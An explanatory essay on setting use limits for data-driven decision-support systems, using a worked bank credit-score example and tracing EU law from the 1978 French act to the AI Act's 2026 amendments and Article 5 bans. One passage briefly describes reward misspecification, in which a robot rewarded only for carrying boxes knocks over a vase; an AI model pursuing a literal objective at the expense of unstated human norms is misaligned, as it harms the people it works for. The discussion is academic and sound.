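# Setting limits on the use of data-driven decision-support systems

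## What a decision-support system is and what a limit on its use contains

A decision-support system is software that uses data to produce a score, ranking, prediction or recommendation that informs someone's decision. Banks use such systems when considering loan applications, hospitals when choosing treatments, welfare offices when picking claims to check, courts when setting bail or sentences, and armed forces when selecting targets. Many of these systems are data-driven, which means that a statistical procedure derives their rules from past cases instead of a person writing them. In lending, for example, the procedure finds a pattern in the records of people who did and did not repay.

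A use limit specifies which decisions a system may be used for, whom those decisions may concern, what role the system may play and under what conditions. Some limits are outright bans, but most permit a use with restrictions.

### From records to a decision

Suppose a software company builds a credit score for a bank. It starts with 10,000 old loans, of which 800 ended in default, so the base rate (the share of a population that has the condition the system predicts) is 8%. For each loan the company knows how many payments the borrower had missed on earlier debts, what share of income went on debt, and whether the borrower repaid. A standard method called logistic regression finds the weights that best fit those outcomes. Say it yields

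z = −3 + 0.8 × (missed payments) + 2 × (share of income spent on debt)

and that the formula 1/(1 + e^(−z)) converts z into a probability of default. An applicant with one missed payment who spends half their income on debt gets z = −1.2, or a probability of about 23%. An applicant with no missed payments who spends a quarter of their income on debt gets z = −2.5, or about 8%. Those percentages are the scores. They summarise what happened to similar people in the past and carry no information about why, so a payment missed in hospital counts the same as one missed at a casino.

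A score becomes a recommendation once someone picks a threshold, the score at which the output triggers an action. If the bank earns €1,000 in interest on a repaid loan and loses €6,000 on a default, it breaks even where 1,000 × (1 − p) = 6,000 × p, with p the probability of default. This gives p = 1/7, or about 14%. At that threshold, the system recommends refusing an applicant at 23% and approving one at 8%. A public development fund might count another €2,000 of benefit to the town for every repaid loan. Its break-even point would be 1/3, or about 33%, so the same model with the same data would recommend approving the applicant at 23%. The threshold depends on what the lender values, which cannot be determined from the loan records.

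Either choice produces errors. If the score is accurate, about 77 of every 100 applicants who score 23% would repay and about 23 would not. The bank refuses all 100, so about 77 are false positives, meaning they were wrongly flagged. The fund lends to all 100, so about 23 are false negatives, meaning they should have been flagged but were not.

A person or a rule still has to turn the system's output into a decision. In plain support, a loan officer sees "23%" beside the application and no suggested action. With a recommendation, the screen shows "refuse" and the officer confirms or overrides it. Under full automation, the software sends the refusal letter, which makes this a solely automated decision, meaning one taken without meaningful human involvement. The bank can switch between these arrangements in an afternoon without changing the model, so inspecting the model will not reveal which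 one is in use. The arrangements can also be hard to tell apart in practice. If an officer has four minutes per file and confirms every "refuse", the process is very close to full automation, even though the officer signs each decision.

The software company in this example is the provider, the organisation that develops a system or puts it on the market. The bank is the deployer, which uses the system in its own work. The loan officer is the decision-maker, the person or body with the authority to take the decision, and the applicant is the affected person. A bank that builds its own score is both provider and deployer. Full automation makes the decision-maker harder to identify. In *Minding the machine*, the legal scholar Bygrave (2000) suggested that it could be the person responsible for programming the software. If the bank bought its score, that person would work for the provider, and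 it seems odd to say that they have authority over the bank's loans.

### The first limits

Joseph Weizenbaum, the MIT computer scientist who wrote the early chatbot ELIZA, argued in his 1976 book *Computer Power and Human Reason* that some decisions should be kept away from computers. The New Republic's *Does It Hold Up?* quotes the book's central line, "we ought not now to give computers tasks that demand wisdom". Weizenbaum's stated reason was that nobody yet knew how to make computers wise.

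The summary in Just Tech's *Computer Power and Human Reason* makes a stronger claim, that computers will always lack compassion and wisdom, so people should never let them make important decisions. This claim rests on Weizenbaum's distinction between deciding, which is computation that can in principle be programmed, and choosing, which comes from judgment and takes in things that are not mathematical, such as emotions. In the loan example, a lender who compares 23% with 14% is deciding, while one who lends anyway because the missed payment fell in the week of a funeral is choosing. An objection to what nobody can "now" build loses force as machines improve. The claim about choosing does not depend on error rates, but it assumes that no computation could ever amount to judgment, which plenty of people do not accept.

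Section 2 of France's *Act 78-17 on Data Processing, Data Files and Individual Liberties* (1978) barred courts from basing any decision involving "an appraisal of human conduct" on automatic processing that described the person's profile or personality. Government offices and private firms could not base such a decision *solely* on that processing, so a bank, unlike a judge, could use a profile if it also took something else into account. Section 3 gave people a right to know and dispute the data and logic behind results that someone asserted against them.

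Bygrave counted less than a handful of countries with similar provisions before the European Union (1995) adopted its Data Protection Directive. Article 15 required member states to give every person the right not to be subject to certain decisions based solely on automated processing. The right covered decisions that had legal effects on the person or significantly affected them, where the processing was meant to evaluate personal aspects such as work performance, creditworthiness, reliability or conduct. Such a decision was still allowed in the course of a contract if the person got what they had asked for or had safeguards, such as a chance to put their point of view. It was also allowed where a law authorised it and protected the person's interests.

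Bygrave quotes two reasons that the European Commission, which drafted the directive, gave for an earlier version of the article. The first was that people should be able to take part in decisions that matter to them, which they could not do if institutions judged them on a "data shadow" alone. The second was a fear that a machine's result looks so objective that a human decision-maker "may attach too much weight" to it. This tendency to accept a system's output without enough checking is now called automation bias.

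The Commission's second reason fits the article badly. Automation bias affects people who receive recommendations, and a rule about *solely* automated decisions seems not to cover them. Bygrave's reading narrows this gap by treating a decision as solely automated whenever no person exercises real influence on the outcome, even if an official formally signs it. Bygrave also pointed out a weakness that remains under any reading. Article 15 required states to create a right, and a state could comply by merely letting people object, so automated decisions could continue for everyone who did not. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) replaced the provision in 2018.

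### The parts of a use limit

Article 15 mainly regulates the role that the output plays. A limit that a loan officer could follow has to specify more. Here is one that the bank might write for its credit score.

| Part of the limit | What the bank permits | What this keeps out |
|---|---|---|
| The decision | Whether to grant a personal loan of up to €20,000 | Setting interest rates, screening job applicants |
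| The population | Adults with at least two years of credit history | Newcomers to the country, small firms |
| The permitted user | Loan officers who have completed training | The marketing department, outside debt collectors |
| The role of the output | A recommendation that the officer weighs with the rest of the file | Automatic refusal letters |
| The conditions | The officer records a reason, and the applicant can ask for it | Refusals that cite only the score |
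| The event that ends permission | Two years pass, the provider changes the model, or defaults drift well away from the predictions | Indefinite use of an ageing model |

The population row is needed because a model fitted to people with long credit histories is based on little data about anyone else. The rows for the decision and the permitted user guard against function creep, the gradual spread of a system or its data to purposes nobody approved. Creep rarely looks like a violation at the time. For example, a marketing department might ask for the scores to avoid mailing loan offers to people who would be refused, and nobody would object. In France, section 44 of a 1978 law punished the use of personal data for a purpose other than the declared or authorised one with one to five years in prison and a fine of 20,000 to 2,000,000 francs.

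Most instruments cover only some of the six parts. Article 19 of the European Union's 1995 directive required an organisation notifying the authorities of its data processing to state who it was, its purposes, the categories of people and data, and who might receive the data. These items come close to covering the first three rows of the table. The list doesn't include how much weight a decision-maker may give the output or an event that ends permission, although organisations did have to report changes to what they had notified.

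A provider usually writes a statement of intended purpose, which sets out the use, context and conditions for which it offers the system. A deployer's use limit can be much narrower. For example, a provider might offer a score for any kind of consumer credit, and a bank deploying it might allow it only for small personal loans.

### When control happens, and through which instrument

Control over a system can come before or after its use, and the 1995 directive provided for both. Article 20 required member states to identify the kinds of processing likely to present specific risks to people's rights and to make sure that someone examined them before they began. Articles 22 to 24 provided for a remedy in court, compensation from the organisation responsible, and sanctions after a breach. Prior examination can stop a bad use before it affects anyone, but the examiner has only a plan to assess.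 A court can assess real decisions, but only after they have affected people, for example by denying an applicant a loan.

Two further kinds of control apply to the decisions themselves. In an override, a decision-maker departs from the system's output before the decision takes effect. In an after-the-fact review, the deployer, a regulator or a court examines decisions already made, one by one or in bulk.

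Prior control can also be weaker than it sounds. The French act required public bodies to obtain a reasoned opinion from a new data protection commission before they processed personal data. If the commission did not respond within two months, a period its chairman could extend once, its silence counted as approval.

Limits reach deployers through four main instruments. A statute, such as section 2 of the French act, binds everyone within its scope whether or not they agreed to it. A regulator's clearance applies to a particular system. For example, the AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, requires an outside assessment of some high-risk systems before they go on the market. Where the provider has built such a system on its own general-purpose model, the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amends the act, generally makes the Commission's AI Office responsible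 for the assessment, though the office must delegate the testing to accredited bodies. Few decision-support systems will need an outside assessment, because the AI Act requires one only for the biometric uses among the sensitive uses listed in its Annex III. The provider of a credit score, for instance, checks its own compliance.

A contract or licence binds only the parties to it. Under Article 25 of the EU's AI Act, a provider can specify that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one. If a customer does so anyway, the original provider does not have to hand over documentation or help with compliance. Providers therefore have good reason to write the exclusion but little reason to check whether customers respect it.

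The last instrument is internal policy. The bank's credit manual might require a second officer to sign every refusal that follows the score. Such a rule is the closest to the people who make the decisions, and the bank can drop it at any time without anyone else's permission.

### The EU AI Act and its dates

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, sorts AI systems into tiers. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing that its research service updated in October 2026, shows the tiers as a pyramid, with prohibited practices at the top, followed by high-risk systems, systems with transparency duties, and systems of minimal or no risk. The act leaves the bottom tier unregulated. It covers general-purpose models, such as the large language models behind chatbots, in a separate chapter.

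A high-risk use is one that the act permits only under special duties, such as documentation, data quality and human oversight. A system can fall into this tier because it is a safety component of a regulated product, under Annex I, or because its intended purpose is listed in Annex III. Annex III covers eight areas, including employment, education, policing, the courts, and access to essential services such as public benefits and credit. Classification depends mostly on the system's purpose and little on how sophisticated the technique is. A bank's credit scoring of individuals is high-risk, but the same method applied to companies would fall outside the credit entry, which covers only natural persons. Some listed systems are not high-risk if they lack material influence, an effect on the decision large enough to bring a system under a rule.

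The high-risk duties do not apply yet. According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, the original prohibitions have applied since 2 February 2025 and most other rules since 2 August 2026. Two further bans, on systems that generate child abuse material or non-consensual sexual deepfakes, took effect on 2 December 2026. The high-risk duties start on 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses, sixteen months later than first planned, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

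In the preamble to the 2026 amendment, the European Union blamed the delay on late technical standards and on the slow creation of national authorities and assessment bodies. According to the European Parliament, the European standards organisations missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one harmonised standard for the high-risk rules, on quality management, and were still working on the rest.

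If a high-risk system is on the market or in use before the European Union's rules for such systems start, the rules apply to it only if its design later changes significantly. However, systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed. A welfare office that installs a risk score in November 2027 therefore has less than three years to make it comply. A private bank that installs a credit score in the same month can keep it outside the high-risk rules for as long as it makes no significant design changes, which gives the bank a reason to keep using an old model.

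## Why limits written in advance leave cases unsettled

The bank's limit on using its credit score covers six matters, from the size of the loan to the event that ends permission. Loan officers would still soon meet cases it does not settle. This can happen for at least five reasons, and better drafting helps with only some of them.

### General words

In the essay *Verifiability* (1945), the philosopher Friedrich Waismann asked what we should say about an animal that seems to be a cat but later grows to a gigantic size, or dies and comes back to life. Someone who knew every fact about the creature might still be unable to say whether it was a cat, because nobody has decided whether the word covers such a case. Waismann called this the open texture of words. It differs from ordinary vagueness. A bank can remove the vagueness of "large loan" by writing "over €20,000", but no definition anticipates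 every situation, so some open texture always remains.

The legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart applied the idea to law in *The Concept of Law* (1961), using a rule against vehicles in a park. The rule plainly bans cars, but it leaves open whether a child's electric toy car is allowed. The people who wrote it wanted a peaceful park, but they had never weighed a little of that peace against the pleasure of children. Somebody has to weigh them when the first toy car arrives, because neither more facts about toy cars nor closer study of the word "vehicle" will settle the question.

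In 1921 the Dutch Supreme Court had to decide whether a dentist who had tampered with an electricity meter was a thief. The statute covered taking a "good", a word that more naturally describes a physical object than electricity. As the legal scholar Leenes recounts, the court looked to the provision's purpose, which was to protect an owner's assets. Assets generally have some independent existence and value, and people can control, transfer and accumulate them. The court found that electricity shares these properties and ruled against the dentist. Germany's highest court had decided the same question the other way in the 1890s, holding that electricity was not a thing anyone could steal, and the legislature had to pass a special law in 1900.

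The EU's AI Act also leaves cases unsettled. Its high-risk list includes systems that evaluate a person's creditworthiness, but this may not cover a score that a landlord buys to predict whether an applicant will pay the rent. A tenant owes money every month, as a borrower does, but the landlord has lent nothing. The European Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026), its first review of the act's lists, records complaints that the list does not clearly cover tenant screening or scores used to decide who may have a phone contract or an electricity supply.

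### Events that an agreement leaves out

An agreement can also fail when every word in it is clear. In *Incomplete Contracts and Renegotiation*, the economists Oliver Hart and John Moore (1988) observed that parties often cannot specify all the contingencies that matter. In particular, they may be unable to describe future events in enough detail for a court to verify later which one happened. Economists call such a contract incomplete. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) gives the example of a promise to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200. The promise is clearly worded, but it omits what should happen if a hurricane destroys the crop or the peas arrive rotten.

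The bank's contract with its credit-score supplier could have a similar gap. In 2020 many governments let borrowers pause loan payments during the pandemic. If the score counts paused payments as missed, the bank refuses people who did nothing wrong, but if it ignores them, people in real trouble look safe. A contract signed in 2018 would probably not cover either case, or specify who should pay to refit the model.

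Failure of imagination is one of several causes that Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield collect from the economic literature. Thinking through and drafting every term costs money. Some terms are useless because no court could check them. The bank's limit, for example, ends permission when defaults "drift well away from the predictions", and two honest experts could disagree about whether that has happened. A party may also keep quiet on purpose. A provider that knows its score works badly for self-employed people has a reason not to say so, because the bank would then ask for a lower price.

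Some gaps are deliberate and sensible. Two firms that expect to know more next year may plan to renegotiate then, or leave a point for a court to settle with better information. Hart and Moore examined how far a built-in procedure for revising the terms could fill the gaps. They found that the form of such a procedure is severely limited because the parties can always agree to replace the contract. For example, a clause that would impose a bad outcome on both parties loses its force once both would prefer a new deal.

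Someone therefore needs authority to decide cases the contract does not cover. According to the economic theory that Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield summarise, joint profit is highest if that authority goes to the party whose decisions outside the contract affect profit most. This is a reasonable way to divide power between a bank and its supplier, but the loan applicant has no share in their joint profit, so an arrangement that is ideal for both firms may be bad for the applicant. This is one reason for setting some terms by statute.

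Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield applied this theory to AI. A designer who gives a system a reward function, a formula that scores its behaviour, is much like someone drafting a contract. If the formula rewards a robot only for carrying boxes across a room, the robot will knock over a vase in its path. A person hired to carry the boxes would walk around the vase, even though their contract doesn't mention vases either, because law and custom add terms that nobody wrote down. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield call misspecified rewards "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable" and conjecture that any robust solution will have to draw on such outside norms.

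Unlike the robot in the 2018 example, current language models, which learn from vast amounts of human writing, can usually work out that vases matter. A credit score still has the robot's limitation, since nothing in the bank's formula could register that a payment was late because of a government scheme. The people working with the score have to supply any unwritten terms.

### Effects that appear late

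In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described what is now known as the Collingridge dilemma. People can change a technology cheaply while it is young, but they cannot yet foresee its effects. By the time the effects are clear, firms and customers depend on the technology, and changing it has become slow and expensive.

When the European Commission consulted member states for its review of the AI Act's lists of banned and high-risk uses, most of those that responded saw no need for changes yet, mainly because they had no evidence to judge by. The bans were new, the rules for enforcing them did not yet apply, and the duties for high-risk systems were not yet in force.

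The Commission also searched a database of AI incidents kept by the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, and found 3,791 reports between January 2024 and May 2025. Almost half fell outside the act or under other EU laws, and about 30% deserved a closer look. Because the database draws mostly on news coverage and gives short summaries, the Commission avoided exact proportions for many of its findings. The database also probably misses much of the harm from decision-support systems. People wrongly refused a loan because of a score may never learn that the same thing happened to others, so their cases are less likely to make the news than a deepfake of a politician.

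The act's exemption for old systems makes the second half of the dilemma worse. By the time there is good evidence on credit scores, private banks will have built their procedures around scores that the exemption protects.

The dilemma is weaker for some systems than for others. Lenders have used statistical credit scores for decades, so a regulator can learn a good deal from past use. Collingridge advised preferring choices that are easy to reverse. For a bank, this could mean trying the score in two branches first, or keeping enough trained loan officers to return to manual decisions. Both cost money, and the spending looks wasteful as long as nothing goes wrong.

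### Drift and redesign

A limit that fits a system's original use can still fail because the use changes, a problem known as function creep. In *The concept of function creep*, Koops (2021) found that hundreds of publications a year used the term but that nobody had written a paper about the concept itself. Koops defines it as a change in what a data-processing system properly does that is "imperceptibly transformative and therewith contestable". In other words, each step looks like a small extension of the existing use, but together the steps produce a different activity, and people have grounds to demand a debate that never took place.

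Suppose the bank is short of staff and a branch manager uses the score to decide who gets an appointment this week. Applicants with poor scores wait a month, and some give up. The limit permits using the score to decide whether to grant a personal loan, and nobody has been refused one. The manager could say in good faith that using the score this way is only scheduling.

Creep can also happen in the open. Eurodac, the EU's fingerprint database, started in 2003 to help establish which member state should handle an asylum claim. A 2013 law let police search it when investigating terrorism and other serious crimes. A 2024 law added facial images and lowered the age at which authorities collect the data from fourteen to six. The legislature approved every step, so nobody broke the limit. The word "imperceptibly" in Koops's definition fits this case a little awkwardly, though a member voting on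 one amendment may well not have seen how far the database had moved from its first purpose. Koops also defines the change as contestable, which leaves room to argue that some new uses are worth having.

Redesign, unlike creep, is intentional. When a legal duty depends on a definition, a firm can save money by changing its product just enough to fall outside it. One member state raised the example of self-help therapy chatbots with the European Commission. A chatbot marketed for specific mental health conditions is probably a medical device, subject to strict controls. If its maker presents it as a wellbeing tool, it may escape those controls, although it might still affect how users handle their mental health. The Commission thought most such chatbots also fall outside the current high-risk list.

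A small change to the bank's credit score could make it unclear whether the AI Act applies. The Act covers systems that infer from their input how to produce an output, and the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) stress that this excludes some automated decision-making software. An employee could turn the bank's formula into a points table, with four points for each missed payment and one for every tenth of income that goes on debt. Refusing everyone with more than six points would give applicants almost exactly the same decisions as the model with its 14% threshold. The bank could then argue that a person wrote the table and that it infers nothing because it only adds up points. A regulator would reply that the weights came from 10,000 old loans. I am not sure which argument would succeed.

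### Rules and standards

A legislature that knows this can still choose when to decide what the law requires. *Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) distinguishes two kinds of legal command by when their content is decided. The content of a rule, such as a speed limit of 90 kilometres an hour, is fixed before people act. With a standard, such as a duty to drive at a reasonable speed, a court or an official decides the content afterwards, when applying it to what someone did.

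*General Characteristics of Rules* (Kaplow, 2012) separates how finely a law distinguishes between kinds of behaviour from when it draws those distinctions. Kaplow points out that the common complaint that rules catch harmless cases and miss harmful ones confuses the two. A simple rule will often make these errors, but a rule with forty exceptions might match what a thoughtful judge would decide, though it would take a great deal of work to write.

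The choice between a rule and a standard depends partly on how often the question comes up. Suppose a regulator wants to control when banks may rely on a score for people with short credit histories. A rule costs €200,000 to draft, because the regulator must settle the details beforehand, and then €10 per case to apply. A standard, such as "only where the score is reliable for that applicant", costs €20,000 to draft and €100 per case, because someone has to work out each time what "reliable" requires. For n cases, the rule costs 200,000 + 10n euros and the standard costs 20,000 + 100n, so the rule is cheaper above 2,000 cases.

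The cost of wrong results can reverse the answer. If the rule gives the wrong result in 8% of cases and the standard in 4%, and each mistake costs someone €3,000, mistakes add an average of €240 per case to the cost of the rule and €120 to that of the standard.

| Number of cases | Rule | Standard | Rule, with mistakes | Standard, with mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | €205,000 | €70,000 | €325,000 | €130,000 |
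| 2,000 | €220,000 | €220,000 | €700,000 | €460,000 |
| 10,000 | €300,000 | €1,020,000 | €2,700,000 | €2,220,000 |

When the cost of mistakes is included, the standard is cheaper both to draft and to apply, so it costs less than the rule however many cases there are. The two cost the same per case when the rule's error rate is three percentage points higher, because 3% of the €3,000 cost of a mistake is €90, the amount the rule otherwise saves per case. But if hurried officials decided 6% of cases wrongly under the standard and only 3% were decided wrongly under the rule, the rule would be cheaper from 1,000 cases upwards.

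The costs of drafting and applying a rule appear in somebody's budget, but the applicant bears most of the cost of a wrong refusal. A regulator that counts only its own spending could therefore choose the rule in the bottom row and believe it had saved €720,000.

A rule also has to last long enough to recover the cost of drafting it. At 600 cases a year, there are 2,400 cases in four years, and the rule costs €224,000 against €260,000 for the standard, excluding the cost of mistakes. If the technology changes after two years and the regulator has to redraft the rule at full price, the rule's total rises to €424,000. Standards are therefore preferable for fast-changing systems, even when there are many cases. A standard also has open texture, because the meaning of "reliable" is unsettled, and the first banks to act under it have to guess what it requires. But once a court has ruled on a few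 typical situations, later cases cost less to decide.

### How the EU revises its own lists

EU legislators expected to get things wrong in the AI Act, and they had recent experience of doing so. According to the European Parliament, the chapter on general-purpose models was among the changes that it and the Council, which represents the member states, made to the Commission's 2021 proposal. The act therefore combines fairly precise lists with procedures for changing them.

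The Commission must assess every year whether the list of high-risk uses in Annex III and the bans in Article 5 need amending. It can change Annex III through a delegated act, a measure that the Commission adopts itself and that Parliament or the Council can block. A new use must fall within one of the annex's eight areas and pose at least as much risk as the uses already listed. To remove a use, the Commission must show that it no longer poses a high risk and that removing it would not lower the overall level of protection. The Commission can also change the conditions under which a listed system is not classed as high-risk.

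Larger changes take longer. Only new legislation can alter the bans. Under Article 112 of the European Union's act, the Commission must report by 2 August 2028, and every four years after that, on whether the eight areas need extending. A harmful use outside those areas may therefore go unaddressed for a long time.

The first yearly review appeared in May 2026, almost 22 months after the act entered into force, and its incident data ended in May 2025. The European Commission had received 547 responses to a public consultation, about a fifth of which asked for additions to the high-risk uses or areas, but it proposed none. It put tenant screening, debt collection and several other uses on a list for monitoring. One member state had asked to include systems that help authorities grant driving or firearms licences, but the Commission found "scant evidence" that including them was justified.

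That caution follows from the test in the act, which requires a demonstrable risk comparable to those already listed. New worries or new technology are not enough. The test protects firms from rules based on speculation, but it also means that there usually has to be evidence of harm before a system can be added to the list. Systems outside the list are not subject to the high-risk documentation duties that might produce this evidence, so the Commission depends on journalists, researchers and complaints for it.

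The review did identify one clear gap. The existing bans on manipulative and exploitative systems did not cover software that makes sexual images of real people without their consent, because such software does not manipulate its victims into harmful behaviour. By then, a bill to amend the act, mainly to postpone the high-risk duties, was under negotiation. The version the European Parliament approved in June 2026, by 423 votes to 57 with 174 abstentions, banned these systems and those that generate child abuse material. It became law in July, less than eight months after the Commission proposed the original bill. Closing the gap would probably have taken longer if no bill had been under way.

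These bans also apply to some systems whose stated purpose omits the forbidden output. The European Union's amended text prohibits marketing a system if its design makes that output a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" and the provider has not added reasonable and adequate safeguards. A provider therefore has to change what the product can do, not just relabel it. This creates more uncertainty for honest firms, since "reasonable and adequate" is a standard, and nobody will know quite what it requires until authorities and courts have applied it.

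Legislators who can revise limits can also keep postponing them. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the 2026 changes "more cosmetic than real" and argues that the EU only delayed its excessive demands on high-risk systems instead of removing them. This criticism overstates the case for the amendment as a whole, since the new bans are substantive, but it fits the treatment of high-risk systems better. Firms that prepared for the August 2026 deadline saw it moved, and they may take the next one less seriously. Colorado, meanwhile, has replaced its 2024 AI law altogether.

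### What clear rules still do well

There are still good reasons to write clear rules. Defenders of clear rules say the rules tell people in advance what they may do, restrain officials, and settle most cases, because most cases are obvious.

The last claim is largely right. A lorry is plainly a vehicle under the rule for Hart's park, and the bank's score for personal loans plainly evaluates creditworthiness. Bennett Moses (2007) makes the related point in *Recurring Dilemmas* that not every new technology generates litigation. The incident review also offers some support. The European Commission judged that the existing entries probably covered a substantial portion of the incidents in the high-risk areas, including an algorithm that wrongly flagged people on housing benefit for fraud investigations. A "considerable number" were not clearly covered. Without exact figures, we can say little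 more than that the list settles many cases and leaves many others open.

Advance notice matters most to those who act often enough to learn the rules. A loan officer who handles thousands of files benefits from a limit stated as €20,000 rather than "a modest sum". Most applicants will never read the limit, but a clear rule makes it easier for an adviser to tell them whether the bank broke it. Notice also helps firms that want to avoid a duty, because they learn exactly where it stops. A bank, for example, would have no reason to make the points table unless it knew what the definition covers.

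Rules restrain officials when a breach is easy to see. An official who is barred from using a score has to hide any use of it, but one who may give it "appropriate weight" can justify almost any decision afterwards. The restraint weakens when a rule covers something visible that only stands in for what matters. In a standard example from economics, cited by Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, teachers paid by test scores spend more time on test preparation and less on creative problem-solving. Similarly, officers who must record a reason for each refusal will record one, but an officer with four minutes per file can do so by choosing from a menu.

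Clear rules work best for acts that are common, easy to observe, and usually right or wrong whatever the circumstances. A bank, for example, can forbid refusal letters that no officer has approved. But it would struggle to write a rule for an applicant who missed a payment while in hospital, and would do better to tell its officers to consider why a payment was missed and give them time to do so.

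## Deciding which uses to forbid outright

A bank could write a careful limit for a system that it should never have bought. Before anyone settles who may see a score or how much it counts, someone has to decide whether to allow the use at all. Five questions help, in this order:

1. May the decision rest on a prediction at all?
2. Does the predicted quantity match what the decision is about?
3. Does the system do better than present practice?
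4. Can someone undo an error?
5. Would a less intrusive means do?

It saves work to ask first whether prediction has any place in a use, then whether the model predicts the right thing, and only then how accurate it is. Greater accuracy cannot justify a use in which prediction has no place, and it matters little if the model predicts the wrong thing. The textbook chapter *When is automated decision making legitimate?* likewise puts legitimacy before other questions of fairness. If a government uses facial analysis to oppress people, making the software equally accurate for every racial group does not help them.

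### Whether the decision may rest on prediction

Some decisions concern what a person has already done. A court trying someone for stealing a car needs evidence about that theft. Even if most people with a similar record steal again, that does not show that the defendant stole the car.

Sentencing is a harder case. A sentence partly condemns the offender for the crime, and a reoffending score has no bearing on how much condemnation the crime deserves. This is a reason to keep such scores out of sentencing, even as advice. But many legal systems also ask judges to protect the public, which requires some guess about what the offender will do. The argument is therefore stronger against using scores to set the punishment than against using them to judge how dangerous the offender is.

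Lending involves prediction, but that does not justify a lender's use of every predictive system. *Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) argues broadly against systems that use machine learning to predict a person's future and then make decisions about that person based on the prediction. The bank's credit score fits this definition. Software that applies hand-written welfare rules does not, because it doesn't use machine learning. Software used to choose which streets police patrol also falls outside the definition, because it isn't used to make decisions about individuals.

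Wang and colleagues reviewed 387 reports, articles and web pages, found 47 possible examples and studied eight in detail. The developers of these eight typically promised accuracy, fairness and savings. Wang and colleagues argued that seven recurring flaws undermine these promises and are hard to fix with better engineering. They concluded that such systems are "presumptively illegitimate", so a deployer should have to justify using one before critics have to prove harm.

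One flaw is that an accurate prediction may not lead to a good decision. A college might correctly predict that two students will drop out, one because of failing grades and the other because of a move to another city. Tutoring could help only the first, but the prediction does not distinguish between them. Decisions can also change the predicted outcome. For example, a higher interest rate makes a loan harder to repay.

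Jon Kleinberg, a computer scientist, and several economists had argued earlier that many policy problems avoid this difficulty. Someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella needs only a forecast, because umbrellas do not affect the rain. Wang and colleagues replied that they had found no real case like it. A forecast is not enough even for bail decisions. Jailing a defendant prevents a missed court date, but a court could send reminders instead, and a forecast of who will fail to appear does not show whom a reminder would help. Wang and the same colleagues later joined Liu, Raji and others in writing *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025), which treats the introduction of a decision-support system as a policy change with its own effects to study.

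### What Article 5 bans

The EU has decided that no safeguard is enough for a few uses. Article 5 of the AI Act contains ten bans, including two added in 2026. According to the online guide *EU AI Act prohibited practices*, a breach can cost a firm €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover, and no exemption depends on the affected person's consent. The bans on social scoring and crime prediction matter most for decision-support systems.

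The social-scoring ban covers systems that evaluate or classify people over time by their social behaviour or their known, inferred or predicted personal characteristics. Many credit scores would fit that description, but the ban applies only if the score leads to unfavourable treatment that meets at least one of two conditions. According to the wording reproduced in *Article 5*, by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, the treatment must occur in settings "unrelated to the contexts in which the data was originally generated or collected", or be "unjustified or disproportionate" to the behaviour.

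A bank that uses repayment records to decide on a loan is using them in a related context, and refusing a risky loan is hardly disproportionate. If the bank sold the score to a school that ranked applicants by it, the context would be unrelated. If a housing office evicted tenants because two noise complaints had lowered their score, the context would be related, but the penalty would probably be disproportionate. Whether the ban applies therefore depends on how someone uses the score. The ban also leaves much open to interpretation. An unpaid phone bill seems related to a loan and a dating profile does not, but a record of supermarket purchases could be judged either related or unrelated.

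The European Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act would have banned social scoring only when done by or for public authorities. The *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act* confirm that the final ban also covers private firms.

The crime-prediction ban covers only systems that assess the risk of a person committing a criminal offence "based solely on" profiling or an assessment of personality. Profiling means evaluating someone by automated processing of their personal data. The act's preamble gives examples of such data, including nationality, place of birth, number of children, debts and type of car. Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* traces the ban to the principle that people should be judged by their actual behaviour, not their predicted behaviour.

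The ban exempts systems that support a human assessment of a person's involvement in a crime, provided that the assessment is "already based on objective and verifiable facts" directly linked to criminal activity, as WilmerHale's *Prohibited AI Practices* (2024) paraphrases it. Suppose a detective has a witness who saw a suspect's car outside a burgled shop, and uses software to check whether the suspect's phone records fit. The software supports an assessment that began with a fact about the burglary. A second detective has no suspect and asks the software which residents of a district are likely to become burglars, given their age, debts and address. The ban covers this use even if the detective reviews every name, because the review doesn't start from facts about a crime.

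A human reviewer is therefore not enough to take a system outside the ban. The reviewer also needs facts that do not come from the profile, and the word "already" suggests that these facts must come before the profile. This is stricter than the 1995 directive's rule on solely automated decisions, under which it was enough for a person to have real influence on the decision, whatever that person knew.

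The words "based solely on" leave a loophole. A police force might add one weak fact to each profile, such as a sighting near the scene, and argue that the assessment no longer rests on profiling alone. Courts will have to decide how much such a fact must contribute to the assessment. The law firm Freshfields notes that the Commission's guidelines list several conditions, all of which must be met for the ban to apply.

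Most reoffending scores probably fall just outside the ban. Annex III classes systems that assess the risk of reoffending as high-risk if they do not rely solely on profiling. An American tool such as COMPAS, which scores defendants partly on their criminal record, would more likely be high-risk than forbidden. A past conviction is a verifiable fact, but it concerns an old crime, so it is not obvious that it should help justify a forecast about a new one.

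### Whether the system predicts the right thing

A model needs a recorded outcome, which is often only a stand-in for what the decision-maker cares about. The table lists the eight systems that Wang and colleagues examined.

| System | What the deployer wants to know | What the model predicts | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | Risk before trial | Re-arrest within two years, or a missed court date | Release or bail |
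| Allegheny Family Screening Tool | Child maltreatment | Foster care or repeated referrals within two years | Whether to investigate a family |
| HireVue | Job performance | Success after joining the firm | Hiring or a further interview |
| Navigate | Dropping out | Varies, for example enrolment next autumn | Offers of help |
| Upstart | Creditworthiness | Repayment or future salary | Loan and interest rate |
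| Facebook's suicide tool | Suicide risk | Whether someone assessed the person as high-risk | A welfare check |
| ImpactPro | Medical need | Healthcare costs | A place in a care programme |
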